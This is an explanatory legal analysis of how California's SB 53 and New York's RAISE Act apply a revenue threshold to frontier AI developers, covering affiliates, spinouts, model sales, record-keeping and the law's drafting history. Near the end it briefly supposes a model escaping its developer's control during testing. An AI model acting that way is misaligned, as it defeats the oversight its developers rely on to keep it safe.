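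The ASSET Unit will lead the office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, but its work also includes data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) noted that the office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November. None of the unit's announced priorities concerns companies that have miscalculated their revenue. A status investigation therefore seems more likely to start with a complaint or an incident than with a systematic search of company accounts.

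### Rules that DIGIT could make

DIGIT could use its rulemaking power under section 1429 to clarify what control and revenue mean and to require developers to include a revenue calculation with each disclosure statement. The section also allows DIGIT to consider other reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers provide information after an incident or send their frameworks to the office.

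The most useful rule for finding missing developers would require every frontier developer covered by the Act to file a short annual statement of its status. A smaller frontier developer could list its affiliates and certify that their combined revenue was no more than $500 million. DIGIT could then investigate a doubtful claim without first having to discover the company. The rule would still miss companies that did not file because they wrongly believed they had trained no frontier model.

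It is uncertain whether DIGIT has the power to do this. The part of section 1429 on further reporting is not limited to large developers, which supports the rule. But the legislature required only large developers to file disclosure statements, and an agency can't use a rule to rewrite a statute. A one-page certificate would be easier to defend than a rule that made smaller developers list their owners and pay fees. DIGIT could also use its annual report, due from 2028, to ask the legislature for a clear answer, because the report may recommend changes to the Act.

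As of December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules under section 1429. New York normally gives the public time to comment before an agency adopts a rule, so an ordinary rule proposed in December would not be final by 1 January. Companies will therefore make their first filings using the Act and DFS guidance. The guidance is useful evidence of what DIGIT expects, but it does not bind a court as a valid rule would.

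### Keeping a status file

Neither law requires a company to record how it decided its status. A company near the threshold should do so anyway, because it may have to explain the decision years later to officials who have never seen its accounts. It can start with the coverage memorandum that National Law Review recommends, which should also record the company's New York connections and any exceptions. A fuller file would contain the evidence for the decision and make common mistakes easy to find.

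| Part of the file | What to keep | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entity chart | The people and companies that control the developer, the companies it controls, and those that share a controller with it, with voting percentages | Leaving out a business that the founder owns personally |
| Computing estimate | Operations for each stage of training, the method of calculation, and the company that directed the run | Stopping the count before reinforcement learning |
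| Control analysis | Shareholder agreements, rights to appoint directors, and the test of control used | Assuming that an investor with less than 50 percent can't have control |
| Revenue calculation | Calendar-year accounts for the developer and each affiliate, internal sales and exchange rates | Using a run rate or financial year, or counting only part of an affiliate's revenue |
| New York connections | Where staff develop the model and where people use it | Treating a headquarters outside New York as an exemption |
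| Conclusion | The date, the people who approved it, and any unresolved legal questions | Reusing last year's answer after a new investment or acquisition |

The revenue calculation should show how much the result depends on a disputed choice. Suppose a lab has $410 million in revenue from outside customers. Its subsidiary has $70 million, including $30 million from the lab, and another company controlled by the lab's founder has $45 million. After removing the $30 million internal sale, the total is $410 million + $40 million + $45 million, or $495 million.

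The lab's $410 million includes $28 million from sales through an unrelated cloud company. Customers paid $40 million, and the cloud company kept $12 million. If the lab was legally the seller, it should have counted the full $40 million, which would raise the total from $495 million to $507 million. Its status therefore depends on one contract. The lab should identify that contract in its file and record why it was or was not the seller, not just write "$495 million, below threshold." If the explanation is weak, the lab should prepare to meet the duties of a large developer.

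The company should date the file and review it each January, just after the test year ends. New York has no grace period, so a group that might pass $500 million should forecast its revenue in October and update the forecast monthly rather than wait until January. It should also reopen the file before it starts a large training run, accepts a major investment, changes its voting arrangements or buys another company.

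Some of the file may be confidential legal advice. Keeping the accounts, ownership chart and computing records separate from counsel's opinions helps the company show officials the facts without giving up confidentiality over the advice. Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping the file, because both laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for that long, and New York's list of former owners covers the same period. Mondaq adds that a company may have a duty to preserve documents once it reasonably expects an investigation, so it should not delete an old calculation after receiving questions about its status.

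Careful records would not protect a developer from liability if its conclusion about its status was wrong. They could still affect the penalty, because a court must consider the severity of a violation and DIGIT has discretion over the daily charge.

### Who has declared so far

In California, Anthropic is the clearest case of a company accepting the legal status of a large frontier developer. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said was for complying with SB 53. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Those frameworks show that the companies had adopted safety policies, but not that they had accepted that status. California has no official register against which to check a company's position.

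As of December 2026, no company appears to have publicly confirmed registering in New York, and DIGIT does not appear to have published its list. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January, but does not report that either has done so. DIGIT's duty to publish the list takes effect on that date, along with the rest of the Act.

Neither state appears to have brought an enforcement action over whether a company is a large frontier developer. The Legal 500 reports that state attorneys general have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, generally under broader consumer-protection laws that do not depend on the revenue test. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, which concerned its compliance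 with the framework, not its size.

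## Whether subsidiaries, spinouts and minority stakes avoid the heavier duties

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count the revenue of every company under the same control, so a group could not escape the duties of a large frontier developer by moving work or money between its companies. It would have to give up control of the company that trains its AI models, or sell the finished model to a company that did not train it.

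Most of the examples below use an imaginary group that had $20 billion in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Its AI lab earned another $60 million from outside customers and is about to train its first frontier model. "Control" here means the power to direct a company's management and policies.

### Arrangements that keep control

If the group puts the lab in a wholly owned subsidiary, the subsidiary becomes the frontier developer when it starts training. Affiliates include any person "controlling" the developer, so the parent's revenue counts, bringing the total to $20.06 billion. The subsidiary would be a large frontier developer even if it had no customers.

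A group with this structure could still avoid transparency reports if a sister company releases the model. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, but the sister is not a frontier developer because it has trained nothing. The state could argue that the subsidiary deploys the model through its sister, or that the sister is a third party and the subsidiary deploys the model by handing it over. Either argument is better than letting a group avoid every transparency report by training the model in one company and releasing it from another. The subsidiary must publish a framework in any case, because that duty does not depend on deployment.

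Moving revenue to a sister company doesn't avoid the heavier duties either. Suppose a lab earns $700 million a year, and its owner sets up a second company to sign the contracts and collect the money. The lab's own accounts might then show only a $50 million service fee from the sister company. But the two companies are "under common control", so their combined revenue is still $700 million, excluding the internal fee. An unrelated sales company would not be an affiliate, but anything it paid the lab would count as the lab's revenue.

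A group could try to split the training between subsidiaries instead, since the statutes add up affiliates' revenue but not their computing. One subsidiary might use 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run, and another might add 9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. If each counts only its own computing, neither exceeds 10^26. But if the parent chose the design and ordered both stages, it has arguably used all 1.8 × 10^26 operations itself, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. In New York, the two subsidiaries also very likely count as one person, because they acted in concert.

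A spinout is a part of a company that becomes a separate company, but its old parent can still control it. If the group sells 40 percent of the lab's voting shares to the public and keeps 60 percent, the lab is still "controlled by" the parent, even if it has its own name, board and stock-market listing. All $20 billion therefore counts toward the $500 million test.

### A spinout with a minority parent

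The result probably changes if the parent reduces its stake to 49 percent in non-voting shares and independent investors hold all the votes. The parent might also take an exclusive licence to sell the lab's models and a contract to supply its chips, but the affiliate definition does not mention licences, exclusivity or economic dependence. If the lab's directors remain free to choose its executives, budget and research, the parent is not an affiliate, and the lab's total is $60 million.

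The former parent would find it difficult to fund such a lab without giving it too much revenue. Licence fees from the parent are ordinary revenue from an outside customer, so an exclusive licence worth $600 million a year would put the lab over the threshold by itself. Computing power provided instead of cash would count too, because standard accounting rules generally treat goods or services that a company receives in exchange for its own as revenue. The parent could lend money or buy more shares, neither of which is revenue. But buying more non-voting shares would put more of its money into a company that it cannot direct.

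The parent may also have "initiated the training" itself if its contract with the lab let it design, pay for and stop the run. Its own $20 billion in revenue would then make it a large frontier developer, whether or not the lab was one.

A parent that trained a frontier model before spinning out its lab remains a large frontier developer because of its own revenue, and it still owes the duties for any frontier models it kept. The spinout could change responsibility only for models that the lab trained afterwards.

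It is less certain when a lab's status changes. Suppose a lab that is already a large frontier developer separates from its longtime parent on 1 July 2027. If the test counts the preceding year's revenue of the lab's current affiliates, which is the reading the text best supports, the lab becomes a smaller frontier developer that day. If the test uses the lab's affiliates as of 1 January, the lab remains large until the end of the year. The Small Business Administration's size rules expressly exclude a former affiliate's receipts once the affiliation ends, but neither AI law has such a rule. A cautious lab would keep performing the heavier duties through December.

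### Microsoft–Inflection and Meta–Scale AI

Two well-known deals show how much a large company can get from a smaller one without buying all of it. Both came before either state's law was signed, and nothing suggests that the companies designed them with a revenue test in mind.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the AI company Inflection's founders and most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority later decided that the hiring and licensing together amounted to a merger it could review, then cleared the deal. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology would not make that company an affiliate of the hiring firm, because it would still have its own owners and directors.

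Inflection would probably have been outside both laws anyway. It said that its Inflection-2 model took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold. But if a frontier developer made the same deal, and more than $500 million of the licence fee counted as revenue in one calendar year, it would be a large developer the next year. By then it would have lost most of the people who could write its framework.

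In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Press reports described the shares as non-voting. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta but stayed on Scale's board. On those facts, Meta's stake and its one employee on the board are not enough for control. If Scale trained a frontier model, Meta's stake probably wouldn't matter, because Scale's own revenue, reportedly about $870 million in 2024, is above the $500 million threshold.

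### Shares handed to existing shareholders

A parent can also separate a lab by giving the lab's shares to the parent's shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Both companies then start with the same owners. If those owners are thousands of funds and individuals who make separate decisions, nobody controls both companies, so they are not affiliates. The lab is then a smaller frontier developer unless its own revenue exceeds $500 million.

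If a founder has 55 percent of the votes in the parent and receives 55 percent of the votes in the lab, the companies are under common control, and the parent's $20 billion in revenue still counts toward the lab's $500 million test.

Control of a spun-off lab can depend more on its voting rules than on who receives the shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes in Meta but only about 14 percent of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. If Meta spun off an AI lab to its shareholders with the same voting structure, Zuckerberg would control both companies. If each share in the lab carried one vote, he would have about 14 percent of the votes and probably wouldn't control it, unless he had other powers over its management.

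Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but neither holds a majority alone. If they split the votes at a separate lab the same way, New York could argue that they were acting in concert and were therefore one controller. California's law lacks the "acting in concert" wording, so the state would have to prove joint control without it. In either state, an agreement to vote together would be stronger evidence than a record of voting the same way.

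### Joint ventures

Suppose two groups, each with $10 billion in revenue, own equal shares of a new company that trains a frontier model. Neither can outvote the other, but if their agreement requires both to approve the budget, the chief executive and the training plan, they control the company jointly and each is its affiliate. The company is then probably a large frontier developer in both states.

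The owners could argue that each of them has only a veto. That argument is weak when two owners make every important decision together, because accepting it would mean that nobody controls the company. The argument is stronger when there are more owners. If ten companies each hold 10 percent and a simple majority of directors decides, no single owner can direct the venture. New York might still treat the ten as one person if they formed the venture to train a model and agreed on how to run it.

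### Selling the finished model

Selling a model may be the simplest way to move it outside the heavier duties. Suppose an independent lab with $60 million in revenue trains a frontier model and sells all rights in it to a software company with $5 billion in revenue, which does no further training. The buyer is not a frontier developer, because it has not "trained, or initiated the training of" the model. It could run the model for millions of customers without publishing a framework or filing an incident report under either law.

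Delivering the model to the buyer counts as deploying it, so the lab must still publish the basic transparency report.

Even if the seller of a model is a large frontier developer, its duties may not cover the model after the sale. SB 53 applies the framework to "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and the incident-reporting duty to "its frontier models". The state could argue that a model remains the developer's because the developer trained it. The seller would reply that a model it has sold, and can no longer inspect or shut down, belongs to someone else. The seller has the better argument about conduct after the sale, but it remains responsible for earlier failures.

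The buyer might still count as a frontier developer. If it ordered the model in advance, it may have initiated the training. If it later fine-tunes the model, it could qualify under the reading that counts all the computing ever used on a model. A large software company would probably want to update a model it had paid so much for, so the gap may be narrower in practice than on paper.

### A new company with no revenue last year

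A company that forms in March 2027 and begins training in September had no revenue in 2026. If nobody with substantial revenue controls it, it remains a smaller frontier developer until at least the end of 2027, however much money it raises. A group cannot avoid the heavier duties by forming a new subsidiary, because the group's 2026 revenue counts as soon as it controls the subsidiary.

Owners might instead move a lab's staff and contracts into a new company each January. This fails if the same person controls both companies, because the old company is an affiliate and its revenue counts. It also fails if the two merge, because the surviving company inherits the old one's legal position. The case is harder if the old company transfers everything and dissolves, because a dissolved company is hard to describe as a current affiliate.

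Courts in California and New York can hold a buyer of a company's assets responsible for the seller's liabilities if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller (*Ray v. Alad Corp.*, 1977; *Schumacher v. Richards Shear Co.*, 1983). Those cases concern liability, not revenue, but a state could reasonably cite them to argue that a company with the same owners, staff and customers as a predecessor also inherits the predecessor's revenue history.

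### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Words that matter | Likely status | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned training subsidiary | "controlled by" | Large | Who must publish if a sister company releases the model |
| Revenue moved to a sister company | "under common control" | Large | Whether the companies really share a controller |
| Spinout with a majority-voting parent | "controlled by" | Large | Very little |
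| Spinout with a minority or non-voting parent, an exclusive licence and a computing contract | "controlled by" | Smaller, if its own revenue is $500 million or less | Contract rights, and whether the parent initiated the training |
| Shares given to dispersed shareholders | "under common control" | Smaller, on the same condition | An agreement among shareholders |
| Shares given to shareholders including a controlling founder | "under common control" | Large, if the founder controls both companies | The lab's voting rules |
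| Joint venture with two equal owners | "controlling" | Probably large | Whether each owner has more than a veto |
| Model sold to a company that did not train it | "has trained" | Buyer in neither tier; seller's tier unchanged | Later fine-tuning, or an order before training |
| New company with no revenue last year | "in the preceding calendar year" | Smaller, unless affiliates exceed $500 million | Whether it continues an older business |

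### Control by contract

A spinout in which the parent keeps a minority stake avoids the heavier duties only if the parent gives up real control. The affiliate definition covers control "directly or indirectly", so the spinout would still count as an affiliate if the parent placed 51 percent of the votes with shareholders who had promised to follow its instructions.

Convertible shares are harder to classify. Suppose the parent's 49 percent is non-voting, but the parent can convert it at any time into shares with most of the votes. The directors would know that they might lose their seats if they disobeyed the parent. The Small Business Administration generally treats such options as if the holder had already used them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such rule. Even so, a right that the holder can exercise at any time looks very much like the power to direct management, unlike one that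 depends on a regulator's approval or begins in five years.

A long list of vetoes could also amount to control. If the parent must approve each annual budget, senior appointment and training run, the lab's board can do little without the parent's permission. The parent's contracts with the lab should be read together, because each one alone might not appear to give the parent control.

### New York's "acting in concert" wording

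New York could also try to treat the parent as part of a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase from the New York State Senate's text. That group might include funds that have agreed to vote with the parent, or the lab itself if the two planned the training run together and the parent supplied the chips and data.

There has to be a limit on grouping the parent with the lab. All suppliers and customers cooperate to some extent, and if any contract were enough, the affiliate definition would have almost no purpose. The phrase is better read as requiring a common plan and joint conduct beyond buying and selling. An exclusive licence with a standard cloud contract would not be enough, but a shared research programme with a joint steering committee might be. No court or regulator appears to have applied the wording to an AI developer yet.

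### What DIGIT learns when a model changes owner

Under the New York State Senate's copy of section 1428, a large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement when the model changes owner, which could alert DIGIT to a sale. The rule would not reveal a sale by a smaller frontier developer, which has no statement to renew.

The section's list of items does not include the buyer's name, although DIGIT could require it on the form. The duty to file applies to large frontier developers, and buying a model does not make a company one, though the state might argue that the renewal rule makes sense only if the new owner files. The rule therefore does little to regulate a transferred model, although it is useful for finding one.

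### When courts disregard separate companies

Courts normally treat a company and its owners as separate, even when the owners formed the company to limit their liability. Courts do make exceptions, and these remain available because both AI laws preserve remedies that exist under other law.

California calls its exception the alter ego doctrine. *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000) sets out the two usual requirements, which are that the company and its owner share such unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and that treating them as separate would lead to an inequitable result. Courts look for facts such as mixed funds, shared offices and staff, and too little money for the company's business. The decision calls the doctrine an extreme remedy and says that a creditor's difficulty in collecting is not enough to justify it. California courts have also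 applied the doctrine to sister companies that operate as a single enterprise.

New York's leading case is *Morris v. New York State Department of Taxation and Finance* (1993). The plaintiff must prove both that the owners completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and that they used this domination to commit a fraud or wrong that caused injury. In that case, the state's highest court refused to make an individual pay tax on boats that a company had bought.

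*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is even closer to the situation of a group that divides itself to limit its exposure. A taxi owner had spread his fleet across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that splitting the business this way did not by itself make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. The pedestrian had to claim that the owner was really running the business for himself and ignoring the companies' separate status.

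These doctrines apply most readily to parents whose revenue the AI laws already count. A parent that dominates a wholly owned lab is an affiliate, so its revenue counts without a court applying the doctrines. A parent with 49 percent in non-voting shares and no power over management is not an affiliate, but a doctrine based on ownership and domination is also unlikely to reach it. Many American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, and a court may instead apply that state's test, which is also demanding.

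The doctrines could matter for collecting penalties. If a parent keeps almost no money in its training subsidiary and the subsidiary fails to report an incident, the subsidiary owes the penalty. But the Attorney General might need to disregard the separation between the two companies to collect $1 million from the parent.

### The clauses that lawmakers dropped

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, vetoed in 2024, addressed that collection problem directly. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated entities jointly liable if they had designed their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or court orders.

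The first RAISE bill, printed in March 2025 as the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), copied this clause almost word for word. Under the bill, if a developer also transferred full intellectual property rights to a model and kept none, the recipient would "be considered the large developer" and take on the Act's duties.

Lawmakers removed the corporate-formalities clause before passing the bill in June 2025. The passed version, a later print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the clause on buyers. That clause applied only if the seller kept none of the rights, so a seller could perhaps have avoided it by retaining a small licence, but the seller would then have remained the large developer.

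Neither clause remains in the current laws. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole New York bill with California's law or veto it, and the compromise replaced much of the text. That may explain why the buyer clause disappeared, but it does not show that anyone considered the clause and decided to exempt buyers from the duties.

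The loss of the corporate-formalities clause probably matters less than it seems, because the clause concerned who would pay for a violation, not whose revenue determined a developer's status. If a lab with a minority parent never became a large frontier developer, it would have no large-developer duties to violate, so a court would have no penalty to collect from anyone else.

The switch from a computing-cost test to a revenue test made restructuring more useful for avoiding the heavier duties. New York's June 2025 bill covered a person that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The New York State Assembly's text valued that computing at average market prices, so free chips from a former parent would still have counted. A spinout that passed the $100 million threshold would therefore have been a large developer regardless of who owned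 its shares, but it may not be one under the revenue test.

### What a group would gain and lose

The gain from restructuring is fairly small for a $20 billion group. If the heavier duties require ten people at $500,000 each, and the group's share of New York's costs is about $1 million a year, restructuring would save about $6 million a year. The group would also avoid the risk of a civil penalty for breaking a public promise about safety, a benefit that is harder to price.

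That risk was larger under the earlier New York bills. The March 2025 version set penalties of up to 5 percent of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing would have faced maximums of $50 million and $150 million. The June version lowered the maximums to $10 million and $30 million, and the current Act lowered them to $1 million and $3 million, so an elaborate restructuring became harder to justify each time.

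Separating a lab from its parent could cost much more in tax than it saves by avoiding the heavier duties. An American parent generally needs at least 80 percent of a subsidiary's votes and value to include it in the group's federal tax return. If a lab with a $3 billion tax loss leaves the group, the parent can no longer set that loss against its other profits. At the 21 percent federal rate, the parent's tax bill rises by $630 million, more than 100 times the saving in the example. The lab may be able to use later losses against its own future profits, so some of the tax relief may be delayed rather than lost.

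Giving the lab's shares to existing shareholders can create a separate tax bill. To avoid immediate tax, the parent must usually distribute at least 80 percent of the voting shares and of each non-voting class, and both businesses must have been active for five years. A young lab might not qualify, and keeping 49 percent in non-voting shares would normally break the 80 percent rule. If the lab was worth $10 billion and the parent's tax basis in its shares was close to zero, the parent could owe about $2.1 billion. It might avoid that bill by having the lab sell new shares to investors instead, but it would have to share future profits with them.

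Losing control of the lab may be the greatest drawback. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on the board, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did. A corporate group whose products all depend on its lab would be unlikely to accept that position to save a few million dollars a year.

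A developer could also avoid the laws more cheaply by training its model with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer could often cut training compute by a factor of about 100 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal when the model answers questions. The extra running costs could be enormous, but a developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations would need a much smaller cut to stay below it, and would keep control of its lab.

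The revenue test is more likely to influence the terms of new investments than to make an established group give up its lab. An investor negotiating its first stake in a lab can choose non-voting shares at little extra cost. It may prefer them anyway, because a stake without control can attract less attention from competition authorities.

### How firms behave near other thresholds

Businesses reorganise to stay below size thresholds when the benefit outweighs the effort. Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in 1989 and gave companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen a simpler way to calculate it. The scheme assumed that most businesses spent 80 percent of their sales on purchases, so they paid 0.6 percent of sales in tax. A company that actually spent 60 percent would otherwise have paid 1.2 percent, so with sales of 500 million yen it saved 3 million yen a year.

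In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009), Kazuki Onji compared the size distribution of corporate groups' companies before and after a Japanese tax began, and found a cluster below the eligibility threshold afterwards. One would expect this if large businesses had placed parts of their operations in separate companies to qualify. The Japanese scheme tested each company separately, so a group could benefit without giving up control. The two AI laws block this method by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

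Japan's general exemption for very small businesses depends on sales from two years earlier, which a new company does not have. Since 2014, a new company has generally lost the exemption if its controlling owner has more than 500 million yen in sales.

A revenue threshold can affect what companies report as well as how they organise themselves. Spain's tax agency monitors firms more closely when their revenue exceeds €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that firms' reported revenue bunched just below that figure. The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave a better paper trail, where closer monitoring is more effective.

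Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found a similar pattern in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016). Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many firms stayed just below that number. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Some US companies have stayed small to avoid a disclosure law. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied companies with close to $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold at which stricter rules on internal controls applied. Some companies below the threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which helped them stay below it.

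These studies make avoidance plausible but do not show how much of it the AI laws will cause. They cover many firms, a large number of which could get below a threshold with a small change. But very few companies train frontier models, and those with billions in revenue cannot get below $500 million by delaying a few sales. A lab expecting $510 million might well postpone a contract until January. With so few developers, though, nobody could detect that behaviour by looking for a cluster in the data, the method Onji used in Japan.

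### Whether any developer has restructured

No developer is widely known to have restructured because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The best-known recent ownership changes, at OpenAI and xAI, did not take either company below the threshold.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. A lab and its investor could agree on non-voting shares in a private contract without recording the reason, and a smaller frontier developer does not have to tell either state why it counts as smaller. New York's duties have also not yet begun. The first useful evidence may come from the RAISE Act's public list, if a developer files a disclosure statement for 2027 and then disappears from the list after its ownership changes.

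## Why lawmakers chose revenue and which developers it leaves out

A lab can raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and still be a smaller frontier developer, as long as its revenue stays at or below $500 million and no high-revenue company controls it. Such a lab avoids the heavier duties without needing a spinout or a non-voting investor. Earlier versions of both laws would have covered it. Lawmakers moved to a revenue test in stages, and the reasons they gave were mostly about protecting start-ups, answering opponents and, in New York, matching California.

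### SB 1047 and the cost of training

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that critics expected this threshold to cover far more than the leading models as computing became cheaper. A later amendment therefore limited coverage to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

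As a rough example of how the two conditions work together, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so SB 1047 would have covered a model just above the compute threshold. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model.

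In his veto message for SB 1047, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected to "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and said the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The same objections can be made to a revenue test, yet he signed one a year later, perhaps because the duties were different. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they do about risk.

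### The working group's advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the regulation of frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, compared four things that a threshold could measure:

- the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, including computing;
- the model's capabilities, as shown by tests;
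- the model's effect on the world, such as its number of users.

The group advised lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the aim of the law. If they want to encourage new companies, for example, an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers may be appropriate. But the group cautioned against generic measures of company size for AI, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and a size test may cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

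The group also advised against relying on training compute alone. It thought compute would work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that may deserve closer attention. SB 53 uses compute in roughly this way, then applies the kind of company-size test the group had cautioned against.

The group cited DeepSeek as a small company with an important model. The example is weak evidence against the revenue test in particular, because DeepSeek's V3 model used only about 3 percent of the 10^26 operations above which SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. The law would exclude V3 even without a revenue test. A better example would be a lab with little revenue whose model has passed that threshold.

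### How $100 million became $500 million

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. It covered any person that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. According to its findings, this threshold captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that was right, the bill already left out companies that could not afford to comply.

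A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenues. The committee cited the working group's concern that compute alone was an imperfect measure and said it wanted to spare smaller start-ups. The amendments also appear to have removed the sentence about highly resourced developers.

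The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July. The proposal gave annual revenue of around $100 million and annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion as examples of possible cutoffs. The committee adopted only the revenue cutoff. A lab with $2 billion in annual research spending and almost no sales would have met Anthropic's spending cutoff but not the amended bill's revenue cutoff.

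The July amendments counted only the developer's own revenue, so a subsidiary with no customers could have stayed outside the bill even if its parent earned billions. By September the definition included affiliates' revenue.

The September amendments raised the figure to $500 million. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) from that month, lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not explain why lawmakers chose $500 million over, say, $250 million, so the figure looks more like the result of negotiation than of calculation.

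The higher revenue threshold meant that fewer developers had the heavier duties, but the September bill also covered some companies that the July bill did not. Under the July amendments, a developer with $50 million in revenue had no duties. In September, lawmakers created the present two tiers, so the same developer now has the basic duties.

### What supporters and opponents said

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said the July version of SB 53 focused only on well-resourced AI companies at the frontier. He presented the bill as proof that safety rules need not prevent success.

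In a support letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, saying that these companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The argument about burdens is reasonable, but the one about powerful models does not support the revenue test, because every company the test exempts has already trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

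The strongest criticism of the test came from three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In a joint letter, they argued that the bill should address "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the working group's warning and said that small companies could create the same dangers as large ones. The groups represent many large technology companies, which would benefit if their smaller competitors had the same duties, and this is a reason to read the letter carefully but does not make its argument wrong.

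### New York follows California

New York's June 2025 bill was closer to SB 1047, although its $100 million test counted a developer's total computing costs for frontier models, not the cost of a single training run. It also treated some distilled models as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million. That rule, which the current Act lacks, could have covered a powerful model that was cheap to build.

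The March 2026 amendments replaced the RAISE Act's spending test with California's revenue test. Consistency between the states explains the choice of revenue better than Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill was too vague, because a dollar figure for computing is also specific. When Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework and would create a common benchmark for leading technology states.

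The change reduced duties for some companies and added them for others. A lab that had spent $300 million training frontier models and earned $20 million would have owed every duty in the June 2025 bill but now owes only the basic ones. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that trained a frontier model for $80 million would have been outside that bill but is now a large frontier developer.

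### The case for revenue

The heavier duties cost money every year, and revenue shows that a company has regular income to pay for them. The ten staff in the restructuring example would cost $5 million a year, which is 1 percent of $500 million in revenue but half of $10 million.

Revenue is also easier to measure than most of the alternatives. Companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and a developer can learn its status for the coming year without testing a model. Cloud sales, grants and internal transactions can be hard to classify, but this affects only companies with revenue fairly close to $500 million. A test based on dangerous capabilities would require experts to agree on what to measure, and a developer might not know the result until it had finished training.

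Another argument for the revenue test is that companies with more revenue usually have more customers, so a fault in their models may affect more people. This is a sensible reason to give more attention to widely sold models, although lawmakers did not emphasise it.

The revenue test's protection for start-ups matters less now than it may later. A company that can pay about $139 million for a training run is not a small business in the ordinary sense. But if the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $4 million after ten years. Many more companies could then train a model above 10^26 operations, and some of them might struggle to pay for the heavier duties. The test would protect those companies, but for now its main effect is to exempt frontier developers that have raised plenty of money from investors but have little revenue.

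### What revenue does not measure

Revenue measures what a company sold last year, not what its newest model can do, how well the company protects the model from theft, or how much money it has in the bank. For a lab with $20 million in revenue and $2 billion from investors, the $5 million annual cost in the example above is a quarter of its revenue but only 0.25 percent of the money it raised.

The catastrophic risks that both laws describe do not depend on a developer having many customers. One malicious user could be enough if a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and a model that escapes its developer's control during testing may have no customers.

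The exemption is hardest to justify for models that a company uses only in-house, because a smaller frontier developer does not have to report on them unless an incident occurs. A lab that does not release its best model is also likely to have little revenue, so the revenue test exempts the kind of lab that the states would otherwise know least about.

Models that anyone can download raise a similar problem. A lab may earn little from a model it gives away, while millions of people use it through other companies. The lab's revenue would then greatly understate how many people use the model.

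The California legislature recognised in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be necessary.

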